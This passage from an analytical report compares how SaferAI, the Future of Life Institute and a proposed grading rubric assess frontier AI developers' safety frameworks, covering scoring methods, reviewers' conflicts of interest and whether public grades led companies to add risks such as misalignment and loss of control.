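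Finally, they accept that reasonable people could score the same passage differently. For example, 25% means that a framework "partially" addresses a criterion, and 50% means that it does so "moderately". To limit disagreement, the team discussed the scores until few differences remained. This should catch careless mistakes, but it is a weaker check than having two people score each framework separately and publishing how often they agreed. SaferAI does print its quotations and reasoning, so outsiders can dispute a particular score. Readers can't do this with the institute's grades, because the institute keeps individual panellists' grades confidential.

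### How wider coverage can earn credit without better safety

SaferAI scores whether a framework includes a risk, so a developer can gain points by naming a risk and promising very little about it. Google DeepMind's coverage score rose from 25% to 75% after it added manipulation to its framework, and this rise added about 2.5 points to its overall score. SaferAI also gave Google DeepMind credit for treating loss of control in more detail, although the company sets no security level for models that reach its misalignment thresholds.

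Google DeepMind's overall score stayed at 20%, so losses elsewhere must have roughly cancelled its gain from coverage. SaferAI marked the company down for vaguer thresholds and weaker monitoring in the same revision. The overall score therefore reflects a trade-off that doesn't show in the coverage score.

xAI is a more worrying example. Its draft framework of February 2025 had specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and that xAI's final framework in August no longer included them. xAI's score for risk identification nevertheless rose from 5% to 22%, mostly because of better risk modelling. Anyone who looked only at that heading would have concluded that xAI had become much better prepared.

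Companies may also find it easier to make ambitious promises if they are unlikely to have to keep them. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI or xAI scored highest. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leading developers could learn from these companies, but recognise that companies with less capable models may face less pressure to do what they have written.

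### Reviewers' interests and shared evidence

SaferAI helped write G42's framework and then ranked it third of twelve. G42 got 90% for its risk committee, external audits and description of the security that dangerous models need. These scores may well be deserved, since a company advised by SaferAI would write what SaferAI looks for. But they are poor evidence that G42 is safer than companies that had no such help. There is also no second opinion from the Future of Life Institute's panel, because the institute doesn't grade G42.

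The institute campaigns on AI policy, and some of its indicators reflect that. Companies can get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute also assesses how companies engage with proposed AI laws. It is reasonable to judge companies on their lobbying, but a company could take safety seriously and still disagree with the institute about a ban.

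These three indicators are among the ten in the information-sharing area, which is one of six. If panellists weighted the ten equally, the three would make up only 5% of a company's overall grade. None of them affects the grade for safety frameworks.

The institute leaves the grading to outside experts and selects people without conflicts of interest. Some panellists still have strong public positions. Sneha Revanur, for instance, founded Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. The institute acknowledges that panellists' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments".

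The reviewers also depend on one another. The institute grades safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and draws on SaferAI's evidence. It grades existential safety using AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research, to which it adds newer work. If the institute and SaferAI both find a framework weak, their judgements therefore rest partly on the same evidence. The same is true when the institute and AI Lab Watch both place Google DeepMind above Meta overall.

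The grading may have become more independent. The July 2025 sheet shows SaferAI's percentages, while the November sheet describes the frameworks in prose. A description leaves panellists more room to reach their own view than a score does. This may be one reason the institute's panel and SaferAI ranked Google DeepMind and Meta differently.

### The rubric proposed by Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung

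*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a different way of grading that would avoid some of these problems. It uses seven criteria with a total of 21 indicators.

| Question | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Would the framework keep risk acceptable if the company followed it? | Credibility; robustness |
| Will the company follow it? | Feasibility; compliance; empowerment of the staff responsible |
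| Can outsiders check? | Transparency; external scrutiny |

The rubric has no separate grade for the number of risks a framework covers. The choice of risks matters mainly under credibility, where a grader asks whether the threat models, thresholds, tests and safeguards together make a convincing case that risk would stay acceptable. The grader looks for a clear causal path, supporting evidence, and agreement among experts. Adding manipulation to a framework with an "exploratory" threshold would do little to raise the credibility grade unless the company could also show that its response would work.

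The second question in the table addresses a weakness that SaferAI admits. A grader would consider whether the company has the staff and money to keep its promises, and whether the people responsible are free of pressure from product teams. Much of this information is private, so the rubric works best when auditors have access to the company.

Alaga and colleagues also suggest surveying independent experts, ideally more than 20, and publishing how much their grades vary. Another option is a Delphi study, in which experts grade a framework, discuss their anonymised reasons at a workshop and then revise their grades. The discussion could reveal misreadings such as the one about Meta's security standards, but participants may defer to the best-known person in the room.

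Credibility is also hard to grade consistently. Alaga and colleagues say the grade should not depend on current best practice. They allow that an ideal framework might forbid training any frontier model until someone could formally verify its safety. A grader who believes that would fail every existing framework, while one who thinks current methods are nearly good enough might give several a B.

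The rubric's authors list other weaknesses. The criteria don't tell a company what to promise, the six grades may be hard to tell apart, and all the criteria count equally even though some probably matter more. SaferAI's checklists are more useful to a company that wants to know which sentence to fix, while the rubric would be more useful for judging whether the promises would prevent harm, but its authors did not apply it.

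### Whether reviews have changed what developers cover

Alaga and colleagues hoped that public grades would start a "race to the top". Stelling and colleagues write that companies often respond to public evaluation, but the four sources they cite only weakly support this. Three are about corporate reputation in general, and the fourth is a 1997 study of contraceptive use among Nigerian adolescents, presumably cited by mistake.

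Developers have said little in public about the scores, and none appears to have published a point-by-point rebuttal. In its framework, OpenAI does give a general answer to complaints about its short list of risks, saying it set a high bar for including risks so that the most severe ones get enough attention.

Several developers have added risks to their frameworks that reviewers had criticised them for omitting. In most cases, they were also under pressure from a new law or code to do so.

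| Change | Earlier criticism | Legal pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind adds misalignment, February 2025 | Stein-Perlman, May 2024 | EU code still in draft; SB 53 not yet law |
| Google DeepMind adds manipulation, September 2025 | SaferAI's 25% for coverage, July 2025 | EU code, final in July 2025, names manipulation |
| Meta adds loss of control, April 2026 | Several reviewers | SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models that evade control |
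| OpenAI adds manipulation and loss of control in a separate document, May 2026 | Critics of its April 2025 revision | EU code names both |

The best evidence that the reviewers had influence is Google DeepMind's addition of misalignment, because it came before the new rules. A Google DeepMind employee had also conceded Stein-Perlman's point about misuse. But the version he criticised already listed misalignment as future work, so the company might have added the risk anyway.

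The later changes fit the legal explanation better. Meta added loss of control, which California's law covers, but not manipulation, which that law mostly doesn't cover. Adding both would have improved Meta's coverage under SaferAI's criteria. The EU code requires both, but Meta has not signed it.

OpenAI introduced its second framework partly to show how its practices fit "emerging global legal and governance frameworks". It has not changed its main framework since April 2025, and in that time SaferAI has published two rounds of scores and the institute has published three editions of its index. The institute links the leading developers' recent updates to approaching American and European compliance deadlines.

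Reviewers' influence is clearer where they worked directly with companies. G42 said that METR and SaferAI helped refine its list of risks, and Anthropic said it designed its policy "in the spirit of" METR's original proposal. In both cases the reviewers acted as advisers, so neither example shows that a bad grade makes a company change its list of risks.

Contact with a company doesn't guarantee lasting influence either. *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, which SaferAI submitted to OpenAI for feedback, praised the company's plan to repeat its safety tests every time effective computing power doubled. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed a fourfold increase, and SaferAI argued that a model could become dangerous before the next test. In the later study, SaferAI gave Anthropic 100% and OpenAI 0% for how often they commit to repeating their tests.
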